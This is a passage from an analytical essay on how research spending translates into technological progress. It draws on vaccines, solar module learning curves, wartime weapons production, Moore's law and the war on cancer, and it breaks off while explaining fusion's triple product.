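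Most of Operation Warp Speed's money went on trials, factories and doses. The vaccine design it paid to test came mostly from earlier research, much of it done on small budgets by people who did not know which virus it would be needed for. Dividing the progress made in 2020 by that year's spending would therefore greatly overstate the returns to research, as the same calculation would for DNA sequencing in 2008.

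### The candidates that failed

Merck, one of the most experienced vaccine makers, abandoned both its candidates in January 2021 because they produced weaker immune responses than natural infection. The US government had put $38 million into one of them. Sanofi and GSK, which had the second-largest commitment in the table, found in December 2020 that their vaccine worked poorly in older people. They had misjudged its concentration and had to repeat part of the testing. A later version won approval in Europe in 2022, when most Europeans had already received other vaccines.

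Australia ordered 51 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine from the University of Queensland. The vaccine used a small fragment of an HIV protein to hold the spike protein in shape. The fragment was harmless, but it caused false positives on volunteers' HIV tests, and the government cancelled the order in December 2020.

CureVac had worked on mRNA for twenty years, and the German government had bought a stake in it for €300 million, but its vaccine was only 48% effective. CureVac had used mRNA without Karikó and Weissman's modification, and a lower dose than its rivals. Its trial also ran later, when new variants were spreading, so these choices may not explain the whole difference in effectiveness. But the result suggests that small technical choices mattered a great deal, and that a government that backed only one candidate could easily have chosen badly.

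### Forty years without an HIV vaccine

Scientists identified HIV in 1983. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. No country has licensed an HIV vaccine. The world spent roughly $800 million a year on HIV vaccine research for much of the period after 2005, or about $12 billion over fifteen years. That is less than Warp Speed's budget, but nearly all of it paid for research and trials, so it was probably more than Warp Speed spent on those.

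HIV is much harder to vaccinate against. It mutates so quickly that one patient can carry many versions, and sugars cover most of its surface protein. It also inserts its genes into the DNA of human cells soon after infection, which leaves the immune system little time to stop it. Almost nobody clears HIV naturally. Most people recover from COVID-19, so vaccine researchers in 2020 already knew that the immune system could clear that virus.

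Janssen used the same harmless virus to carry its COVID-19 vaccine and its HIV vaccine, so the two allow an unusually close comparison. One dose of the COVID-19 vaccine prevented about 66% of moderate to severe cases in its main trial. In an HIV vaccine trial among women in southern Africa, results from 2021 showed about 25% fewer infections with the vaccine than with placebo, a difference small enough to be chance. A second HIV vaccine trial, in men and transgender people in Europe and the Americas, stopped in January 2023 because the vaccine was not working. Since the company and the delivery method were the same, the results most likely differed because the target viruses were different.

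HIV researchers also learn more slowly from each failure. The trial in southern Africa began in 2017 and took almost four years to produce its main result. In the most encouraging trial so far, researchers followed 16,000 people in Thailand for three years and reported in 2009 that the vaccine had reduced infections by 31%. Researchers adapted that vaccine for South Africa and began another large trial in 2016. They stopped the trial in early 2020, when the vaccine had shown no protection.

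## Solar panels and wartime production

In the wartime penicillin effort and the race for COVID-19 vaccines, governments paid for research and factories at the same time, so it is hard to say which kind of spending did more. If costs fall because of research, research spending is the right measure of effort. If they fall because factories gain experience, a government can make a product cheaper by buying a lot of it. Costs may also fall over time because of advances made elsewhere, regardless of spending on the product itself. Solar panels and American weapons from the Second World War provide some of the best evidence on how much each of these causes matters.

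### The learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aircraft engineer, proposed that the cost of building a given aeroplane falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. This is the learning curve, or Wright's law:

c = c₁ × Z^(−b)

Here c is the cost of one unit, Z is cumulative production (all the units made so far), c₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

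At that rate, the cost halves after about 3.1 doublings of cumulative production (0.8^3.1 ≈ 0.5), when the industry has made about 8.6 times as many units in total as before. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year, it doubles about every two years, and the cost halves in about 6.4 years. If it doubles every year, the cost halves in 3.1 years.

The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls when output doubles, whereas r, the returns to research, is the number of times performance doubles when research input doubles. Making more of a product usually involves little research, so a learning rate of 20% does not show whether r is above or below 1.

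### Solar prices since 1976

A solar module is the panel itself, without the installation or wiring. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives a price of $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, both in 2019 dollars. Over the same period, the world's installed capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to about 579,000 megawatts. The price halved 8.1 times while capacity doubled 20.9 times, which gives a learning rate of 24%. The 1976 capacity figure is uncertain, but even if it were 1 megawatt, the learning rate would only rise to about 25%. Capacity grew by 40% a year on average, and the price halved about every five years.

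More recent prices are harder to compare. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026) runs to 2024, but it joins three sources and from 2010 uses prices for modules sold in Europe. By late 2024 Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for about $0.10 a watt. World capacity had more than tripled since 2019, so a learning rate of 24% would have predicted about $0.24. The gap is partly because modules are cheaper in China than in Europe, and partly because of a price war in which most of the largest Chinese manufacturers lost money. Prices below cost exaggerate how much the technology has improved. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that module prices stayed fairly stable between 2025 and early 2026.

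*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora 2026), from the International Renewable Energy Agency, describes the recent levelling of solar power costs as a sign of maturity and forecasts slower declines until 2035. The levelling is only weak evidence that modules have stopped improving, because a complete solar plant cost about $0.67 a watt in 2025, and modules at anything near the Chinese price are a small part of that. Similarly, in DNA sequencing, costs outside the machine mattered more as the machine became cheaper to run.

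Governments created much of the demand for solar panels:

- **Japan** began paying half the cost of household rooftop systems in 1994. It reduced the subsidy as prices fell and ended it in 2005.
- **Germany** passed a law in 2000 that made grid companies buy solar electricity at a fixed price for 20 years. The initial price was about €0.51 per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, and electricity customers paid the difference. Germany was installing more than 7,000 megawatts a year by 2010.
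- **China** at first built factories mainly to export panels to Europe. It introduced its own national fixed price in 2011 and became the world's largest market in 2013.

These policies paid for panels and electricity, and only indirectly for research. Prices fell while the policies were in force, but they had also been falling before.

### What made the modules cheaper

In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) divided the cost of a module into silicon, other materials, and costs that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour and equipment. They estimated these costs for 1980, 2001 and 2012, using manufacturing costs instead of prices to exclude changes in profit. In 2015 dollars, the total cost of a module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

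Dividing the credit is difficult because the improvements' effects on cost multiply. Suppose the silicon in a module costs $100, and manufacturers then halve both the amount they use and the price per kilogram. The cost falls to $25. Either change alone would have saved $50, but together they save only $75. Kavlak and colleagues use logarithms to divide the saving, and would attribute $37.50 to each change here.

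They then assigned each improvement to a broader cause. An improvement counts as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came gradually from routine manufacturing. Economies of scale include savings from larger factories and bulk purchases. Adding up their estimates in this way gives these shares of the fall in cost:

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
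|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 61% | 43% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 46% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% |

In the first period, the largest single improvement was in efficiency, the share of the sunlight's energy that a module turns into electricity. It rose from 8% to 13%, which lowered every other cost per watt. Manufacturers also cut thinner slices of silicon and wasted less of it. After 2001, the typical factory's yearly output grew from about 13 megawatts of modules to 1,000, and this growth accounted for 36% of the saving.

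For the whole period, Kavlak and colleagues credit research with 59% of the fall in cost, scale with 22% and learning by doing with 7%. These are shares of the fall in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001, so they mostly describe those earlier years. In percentage terms, the cost fell faster after 2001, halving about every 5.7 years compared with every 7.4 years before.

The estimated contribution of larger factories depends heavily on the model. In a 2006 study of the period from 1980 to 2001, Gregory Nemet credited them with 46% of the fall in costs, whereas Kavlak and colleagues credit them with 8%. Nemet assumed that all costs depended on factory size and left out materials other than silicon. Kavlak and colleagues' model is more realistic in both respects, but such a large difference is a reason to treat the shares as approximate.

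The small share for learning by doing is consistent with Wright's law, because cumulative production also grows when companies build larger factories or pay for research out of their sales, and the learning curve includes the effects of both. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market caused about 60% of the fall in cost. They reach this figure by adding the contributions from scale, learning by doing and half of research, because companies paid for roughly half of the research. If company research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the figure would be about a third. Both estimates count all the growth in factories as an effect of policy, although some would have happened without subsidies.

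Some of the fall had little to do with spending on solar. Until the mid-2000s, solar companies made cells mainly from silicon that chipmakers had rejected, and they benefited from the chip industry's methods for growing and slicing crystals. Kavlak and colleagues attribute up to 23% of the fall to sources outside the solar industry. This dependence on chipmakers also led to a silicon shortage around 2006, when solar demand outgrew the supply of rejects.

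### Research budgets and straight lines

Katja Grace's comparison in *Superintelligence 6* found little sign that the surge in public funding around 1980 sped up progress in renewable energy. If research contributed so much to progress, a surge in research funding should have had a visible effect. Grace chose renewable energy before she knew the result, partly because she expected its funding to have been unstable.

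A delay between research and products could explain this only if the results arrived gradually, because a fixed delay would just move the faster progress to a later date. Kavlak and colleagues' estimates are compatible with a gradual effect, since research's estimated share is largest in the two decades after the surge. However, their data cover only three separate years, so they cannot show whether progress sped up between those years.

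Private spending would also have made total effort steadier than public budgets. If companies and governments each spent the same amount and governments then tripled their spending, the total would only double. Companies might also have cut their own research because governments were paying for it.

A real effect can also be hard to see on a long chart. The price of solar modules normally halved about every five years. If the surge had doubled the pace of progress for three years, modules would have ended up about a third cheaper than the old trend predicted. On a logarithmic chart of prices from 1976 to 2019, that extra fall would be only about 7% of the total drop.

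Grace looked at several renewable technologies, but they provide less evidence than their number suggests because they shared the same funding surge and oil crisis. The comparison is reasonable evidence that larger public budgets do not quickly speed up progress, but weak evidence that research matters little.

### Cheaper because more, or more because cheaper?

A learning curve drawn from market data doesn't show which way causation runs. More production may lower costs, but lower costs also lead people to buy more, which raises production, and the curve looks the same in either case.

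The economist William Nordhaus showed how misleading this can be. Suppose that unit cost falls at a rate a with time alone and also follows a learning curve with exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d when the price is constant, and each 1% fall in price raises it by a further ε%. If everything grows steadily, someone who plots cost against cumulative production will measure an exponent of

(a + bd) ÷ (aε + d)

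This equals the true b if a is zero, but usually not otherwise. Suppose factories learn nothing, so b = 0, while costs fall by 5% a year, demand grows by 10% a year at a constant price, and ε = 1. Production then grows by 15% a year. The formula gives 5/15, or a third, which implies a learning rate of about 21%. A government that trusted this estimate would expect large savings from buying more units, even though the extra purchases would not reduce costs at all.

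Removing the effect of price on demand would not solve the problem. If demand grew by 15% a year regardless of price, the measured exponent would still be a third. Researchers can try to estimate the effects of time and experience separately. But when production grows steadily, the logarithm of cumulative production rises almost linearly with time, so there is very little in the data to tell the two effects apart.

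### American weapons, 1940 to 1945

Separating them requires an industry whose output changed sharply for reasons other than cost. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies one such case, American military production during the Second World War. US defence spending rose nearly thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and military needs determined most of what the government ordered. In March 1942 the War Production Board stopped considering price when it placed contracts and put speed of delivery first.

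Orders also fell, often before the war ended. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling. Cumulative production kept growing too, though more slowly. Changes like this let researchers compare periods when experience grew quickly with periods when it grew slowly. Any part of the fall in cost that continues at the same pace in both is attributed to the time trend rather than to experience.

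Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of data. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 aircraft, ships and vehicles, partly from Ford's archives. The second gives an early and a late unit cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third consists of price indices for War Department contracts. The table shows their main estimates, with the exponents converted into learning rates:

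| Data | Average fall in cost per month | Learning rate | Share of fall due to time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Leaving out the time trend would have raised the learning rates to 16%, 7% and 12%. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress made roughly similar contributions. This fairly summarises the three results together, but experience accounted for two thirds of the fall in labour hours and only about 40% of the fall in unit costs. Labour hours are also an incomplete measure of cost, because a factory can reduce them by buying more machines.

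In the earlier example, costs halved in 6.4 years while cumulative production grew by 40% a year. Suppose half of that decline came from time alone and half from the growth in production. If cumulative production then began to double every year, costs would halve in about 4.2 years, instead of the 3.1 that the simple learning curve predicts. Buying more would still speed up progress, but by less than the curve implies.

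The results are less certain for contract prices than for labour hours. Lafond and colleagues left out the branch that bought clothing and other common goods because its prices rose. When they allowed each remaining branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out their main result. They also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. They estimated that aircraft companies built about 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it, so they assumed prior experience on each model equal to 20% of its wartime output. Other plausible guesses could raise the time trend's share to about 70%.

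Studies of individual wartime products disagree about the role of experience too. An early analysis credited it with most of the fall in labour needed to build Liberty ships, the standard American cargo vessels. In 2001 Peter Thompson used better records of the shipyards' equipment and found that new capital explained most of the improvement. Kazuhiro Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 bomber plant in Seattle stopped improving when production slowed, unlike productivity on the M-20. Lafond and colleagues found that Mishina's result did not hold across their wider sample, but that the effect of experience varied greatly between products.

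The time trend covers improvements that came with the passage of time rather than with a product's own output. In wartime America these included the results of rapidly growing military research, so the trend does not measure what would have happened without any effort. Lafond and colleagues could not estimate the effect of this research because they had no monthly research figures for individual products. Their experience estimate does not exclude research either. A study they cite of a chemical manufacturer found the closest link between production and falling costs in products for which the company had run projects to improve the manufacturing process. Those projects were worth paying for because sales were large.

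## Computer chips and Moore's law

Lafond and colleagues could not measure how much research contributed to cheaper weapons because they had no research figures for individual products. Chip companies published their research spending, so we can compare progress in chips with the effort behind it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose about 18-fold.

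A chip computes by turning many tiny electrical switches, called transistors, on and off. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and expected this to continue for at least a decade. In 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, which people now call Moore's law. The trend lasted partly because companies treated it as a target. A company that plans for the next doubling will hire more engineers if it proves harder than the last, so progress can stay regular even as each doubling gets harder.

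### Counting the researchers

In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues treated the number of transistors on a processor as doubling every two years throughout. They reported this as 35% growth a year, a continuously compounded rate equivalent to an annual increase of about 41%.

To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment around the world, and divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. If companies spent $1 billion in a year when graduates earned $100,000, that counts as 10,000 "effective researchers", even though some of the money went on equipment. Dividing by wages removes the effect of rising pay. It also gives less weight to less talented recruits, if companies pay them less.

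By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8% a year. The result depends on which spending one counts. When Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors, the increase was only 8-fold. With a broader count that gave less weight to conglomerates and makers of memory chips, it was 26-fold. Intel's research effort alone grew 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

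### Eighteen times the effort and an r of 5

Dividing the two growth rates gives the returns to research:

r = 35% ÷ 6.8% ≈ 5

Over 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times and research effort doubled about 4.2 times, which again gives an r of about 5. Using the narrowest count of the whole industry's research would raise r to about 7, and using the figures for Intel alone would lower it to about 2.5.

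Chips became 18 times harder to improve, but the returns to research were high. Each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before, which compounds to a factor of 18 over 21.5 doublings. The number of transistors grew far more over the same period, by a factor of roughly three million.

In the model, if the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the number of transistors on a chip would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, assuming λ = 1 and β = 0.2. That is ten doublings instead of 21.5, and by 2014 each doubling would have taken about eight years.

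Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to measuring progress in percentages, which is how Equitable Growth measured it. They calculate that each researcher added about 64,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. This is compatible with an r of 5, because β is below 1.

Guzey and colleagues also question the 18-fold figure. They start from the 8-fold count and halve it because semiconductor companies now work on many products besides processors. They then divide by four because talented people went into software instead, and halve again because large, old companies are slow. Research effort per doubling would then have fallen by half. These last three adjustments are guesses, and the one for talent partly repeats the wage measure. Guzey and colleagues also find it implausible that the required effort stayed constant.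 But each of their adjustments raises r. If effort had risen only fourfold, for example, r would be about 11.

Other errors could make the estimate too high. Chips also benefited from better computers and from optics and materials research that the count leaves out, so chip research may account for only part of the five doublings.

### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues applied the same method elsewhere and found much lower returns. The table shows some of their estimates of β, with r calculated as 1/β.

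| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 0.2 | 5 |
| Sales of US public companies | three decades | 3.8-fold | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 10.6-fold | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6.1-fold | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 7.2 | 0.14 |

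The crop figures count only research on seeds. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection raises r to about 0.2 for corn and 0.3 for wheat. Cotton then becomes the only case studied in which research productivity rose.

Research effort grew even more for corn than for chips, yet corn yields roughly doubled once while transistor counts doubled more than twenty times. Chips have one of the faster declines in research productivity in the study because the industry expanded its research so quickly, not because chips were an especially hard problem. Demand for better chips was strong enough to make that expansion worth paying for.

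Medicine has no comparable r because Bloom and colleagues measured its progress in years of life saved instead of percentages. Between 1968 and 2011, the years saved in heart disease fell about fivefold per publication and about 25-fold per clinical trial. In cancer, research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so problems can also get easier for a while.

The low figure for the whole economy is less certain than the one for chips because it measures progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that this measure fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose 38-fold. Recessions and poor management can lower productivity measured this way without any loss of technology.

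*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) supports this doubt with records of all US firms with employees. Patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, and firms with growing patent portfolios still tended to become more productive, but growth from other causes weakened. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, the economy's r of 0.3 understates what research achieved. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be unpatented.

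Even with perfect data, an r of 5 for transistors would not mean that chip research was about 17 times as valuable as research in general. The economy did not become three million times more productive when the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of three million. Doubling the economy's productivity is a far larger achievement than doubling the number of transistors, so it should take more effort.

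### Thirty years of extreme ultraviolet light

Chipmakers use a process called lithography, in which light carries a pattern from a master copy, the mask, to a light-sensitive coating on the silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. By the early 2000s the best machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Chipmakers then printed finer patterns with the same light by putting water under the lens and by printing one layer in several passes, but each extra pass added time and cost.

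Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth that of the 193-nanometre light used in earlier lithography machines. Researchers in Japan and the United States began working on it in the 1980s. In 1997 Intel and other companies formed a consortium that put about $250 million into research at American national laboratories. The Dutch company ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not start mass production with EUV until around 2019. ASML spent more than €6 billion on the research over 17 years. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to contribute about €1.4 billion to ASML's research programmes.

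The physics of EUV light made the lithography machines slow to develop. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors each lose about 30% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten of them, and the source has to be very bright. ASML's machines make the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a glowing plasma. Around 2011 the source produced about 10 watts. Economical production needed about 250 watts, which the source didn't reach until about 2017.

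More money let engineers work on the mirrors, masks and coatings while others improved the EUV light source, but chipmakers could not run the whole process at full speed until the source was bright enough. Much of this research took place before 2014, yet it added no transistors to the chips in Bloom and colleagues' data. If their count of research spending includes EUV, it slightly understates the eventual returns.

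Techzine's *TSMC* puts the next generation of machines, High-NA EUV, at about $400 million each, roughly twice the price of the current one. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years and had reached about $14 billion by 2015. Bloom and colleagues leave factories out of their measure of effort because building them is not research. Measuring effort by factory cost instead would give an r of about 2, or somewhat higher after adjusting for wages.

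### Density, clock speed and cost

Bloom and colleagues describe their measure as density, but it counts the transistors on a whole chip, and chips have also grown larger. Intel's first processor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors on 12 square millimetres. One of its largest in 2014 had 5.6 billion on about 660 square millimetres. Between these two chips, the transistor count doubled about 21 times, but the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about 15 times. Using the number per square millimetre lowers r from 5 to about 3.7, though this figure is rough because it compares only two chips.

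The table compares several measures of progress. Each value of r is calculated assuming that research effort grew by 6.8% a year, although the true rate varied and the 6.8% estimate comes from data that end in 2014.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 2 years | 5 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 1971–2014 | 2.8 years | 3.7 |
| Calculations per unit of energy | after 2000 | 2.6 years | 3.9 |
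| Graphics chip performance per dollar | 2006–2021 | about 2.5 years | 4 |
| Clock speed | 1971–2004 | 2.7 years | 3.8 |
| Clock speed | 2004–2014 | about 47 years | 0.2 |

Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes each second. Intel's chips went from 740,000 steps a second in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, but only to 4.4 billion in 2014. Until about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, so a chip could run faster without producing more heat per square millimetre. By then, lowering the voltage further would have let too much current leak through switched-off transistors. Higher speeds would have overheated the chips, so designers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip instead.

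Returns on one measure therefore fell from high to almost none within a few years, even as the industry's research budget grew. Progress on the other measures continued. Programs that could divide their work among several processors kept getting faster, while those that had to run one step after another gained much less.

### The slowdown by 2026

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Its N2 manufacturing process entered volume production at the end of 2025, and the next major one, A14, should follow in 2028. A14 will fit 23% more logic transistors into the same area, according to *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露! Forksheetスキップの背景と、世界最小6T SRAM実証で見えた2030年への布石* (大原, 2026). A13, a version of A14 due in 2029, will reduce the area by another 6%. Together, these changes would increase the number of transistors per square millimetre by about 30% in four years. At that pace,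 density would double about every ten years.

The slow pace does not come from a setback at TSMC. A14 is reportedly on schedule (Chen 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*), and its development is reportedly going faster than N2's did at the same stage (Shilov 2026, *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update*). If the industry's research effort is still growing by 6.8% a year, the planned gains imply an r of only about 1 for density. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, notes that physical limits and rising costs both affect Moore's law and are hard to separate. TSMC is keeping its existing EUV machines for A13 although a finer, much more expensive machine is available, which fits both explanations.

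Other measures, such as energy efficiency, look better. A14 should use 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, and at that rate efficiency would double in about six years. That is still slower than the 2.6-year doubling time typical after 2000, though better chip designs could add further gains.

Manufacturers can also put more chips in one package. Techzine reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin, an AI processor released in 2026, combines two large computing chips, and that TSMC aims to combine ten by 2028. The number of transistors per package would then grow faster than Moore's law. But ten chips need five times as much silicon as two, so the extra transistors are not much cheaper. Someone tracking transistors per package could therefore conclude that Moore's law is speeding up, even though growth in density has slowed to about a quarter of its old rate.

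### Computers that design chips

Computers have helped design their successors for decades. In the early 1970s engineers drew circuits by hand and cut the patterns out of plastic film, which would be impossible for a chip with billions of transistors. Software now places the transistors, connects them and simulates the chip before anyone makes it. Other programs adjust the mask patterns so they print correctly. Since about 2020 Google has also used machine learning to lay out parts of its own AI chips, although outside researchers dispute how much better it is than existing software.

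With r at 5, the model would predict runaway growth if research effort had grown in proportion to the chips' performance. But people still did most of the research, and effort grew by only 6.8% a year.

Better design software still made some difference. Suppose that each 1% improvement in computers raises effective research input by 0.1%, and that each 1% more researchers raises it by 0.9%. Total input then grew by about 9.6% a year:

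0.9 × 6.8% + 0.1 × 35% ≈ 9.6%

On these assumptions, r is 35/9.6, or about 3.6, instead of 5, because better computers would account for about 13 percentage points of the 35% annual growth. But each 1% improvement in chips adds only about 0.36% to later chips through better tools, so the effect shrinks with each round. The effect would become self-sustaining if computers' weight in research rose from 0.1 to about 0.28, assuming r stayed at 3.6. Nobody has measured the true weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, David Thorstad, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have all used the record of chips in arguments about AI takeoff.

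Manufacturing also limited how fast the feedback could work. TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) quotes TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, as saying that developing a process like A14, building factories for it and reaching large-scale production now takes five to seven years. If software could do two years of that work instantly, the other three to five would remain. Engineers would still have to install the machines, run silicon through hundreds of steps and find out why some chips did not work.

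## Costly programmes that fell short

Chipmakers kept finding improvements for fifty years, but other well-funded research has missed its aims, including work on an HIV vaccine and synthetic penicillin. Three larger examples are the American war on cancer, fusion energy and the artificial intelligence programmes of the 1980s. Each had money and talented people, but they may have fallen short because the money was still too little, because nobody understood the principle behind a solution, or because they depended on a technology that did not exist yet. A bigger budget is an obvious remedy only for the first of these problems.

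### The war on cancer

In December 1969 a citizens' committee founded by the campaigner Mary Lasker ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon he could cure cancer, as KFF Health News' *The War on Cancer at 50* recounts. In January 1971 Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million. He called for the kind of effort that had split the atom and taken people to the moon, according to *President Richard Nixon*, a page from the National Cancer Institute (NCI). He signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971.

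The War on Cancer aimed to eradicate the disease, according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* Some people predicted success by 1976, the US bicentennial. History News Network's *The "War on Cancer" at 50* (2021) says Nixon himself promised this, but Retro Report's *The War on Cancer* attributes the prediction only to unnamed others. By 1975, television news was reporting that the money had produced few results.

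The annual budget of the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) rose from $227 million in 1971 to $1 billion in 1980 and $7.3 billion in 2023, according to The Hill's *America's war on cancer rages on from Nixon's salvo to Biden's moonshot*. If the budget grew smoothly between those years, the NCI spent about $140 billion from 1971 to 2023. After inflation, its annual budget rose a little more than fourfold over that period. These figures exclude spending by drug companies, charities and other countries.

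The cancer death rate rose for the first twenty years. After adjustment for the ageing of the population, it rose by 0.5% a year from 1975 to 1991, according to *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026). It then fell by 1.0% a year until 2001 and by 1.5% a year until 2023, when it stood at 141.4 deaths per 100,000 people. The American Cancer Society's *2026 cancer facts and figures* (2026) puts the fall since the 1991 peak at 34%, which means about 4.8 million fewer deaths than if the rate had stayed at its peak. The fall since 1975 is about 29%.

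The decline in smoking explains much of this. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* (Goddard, Feuer and colleagues, 2024) simulated the American population with and without each of these kinds of progress for five common cancers.

| Cancer | Deaths averted, 1975–2020 | Prevention and screening | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
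| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Prostate (from 1990) | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 160,000 | 100% | negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 80% | 20% |

Tobacco control accounts for about 57% of the averted deaths, screening for 23% and better treatment for 20%. The simulation starts before 1991 and compares the real world with one in which nothing improved, so these are not shares of the fall since 1991. They also understate the contribution of treatment, because the five cancers in the model cause only 42% of cancer deaths and the model leaves out the blood cancers, where drugs have helped most. According to Siegel and colleagues, five-year survival for leukaemia rose from 34% in the mid-1970s to 68% for patients diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, while for pancreatic cancer it rose only from 3% to 13%.

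Survival rates can be misleading, though. If a scan finds a tumour three years earlier and the patient still dies on the same day, survival after diagnosis rises by three years even though the patient lived no longer. The American Cancer Society prefers death rates for this reason.

*Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* attributes most of the fall in lung cancer deaths to people giving up smoking from the 1950s onwards. This fall was the largest gain against cancer, but it owed little to the research that the 1971 Act paid for, because the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer dates from about 1950. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, which helps explain why the overall cancer death rate was still rising in 1990.

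Scientists probably failed to find a cure by 1976 more because they did not know what makes a cell cancerous than because they lacked money. In 1976 a team under Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus reported that a cancer gene from a chicken virus had a close relative in normal cells. In 1982 researchers found that a change to a single DNA base had made a gene in a human bladder tumour dangerous. Imatinib, one of the best-known drugs based on this kind of knowledge, reached patients in 2001. It blocks the protein that drives one type of leukaemia. Researchers had noticed the abnormal chromosome behind that leukaemia four decades earlier, in 1960.

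Government grants paid for much of this work, so the war on cancer did better as basic research than as a search for a cure. Bloom and colleagues found that cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s, which fits this account. Recent lung cancer trends fit it too. The death rate fell by 1.0% a year from 1995 to 2005 but by 4.1% a year from 2013 to 2023, as new drugs added to the effect of less smoking.

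President Biden's Cancer Moonshot, which he relaunched in 2022, aims to halve the cancer death rate within 25 years, which would require a fall of 2.7% a year. At the present 1.5%, the rate would fall by 31% over that period. The Hill reports that some researchers feared another round of promises like those of the 1970s.

### Fusion and the triple product

Scientists have understood the principle of fusion for much longer. When nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, collide fast enough, they merge and release energy. The hydrogen bomb demonstrated this in 1952. A power plant has to keep this reaction going in a plasma, a gas so hot that no solid wall can hold it. The most common design is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls.

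Physicists measure progress by the triple product, which is density (n) times temperature (T) times confinement time (τ). Confinement time is how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. The reason for multiplying these three quantities is fairly simple. Fusion needs two nuclei to meet, so the energy it produces depends on the square of the density. Between about 100 and 200 million °C it also rises roughly with the square of the temperature. The heat stored in the plasma is proportional to density times temperature, and dividing it by τ gives the rate at which it leaks away. Therefore

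fusion energy produced ÷ heat lost ∝ n²T² ÷ (nT/τ) = nTτ

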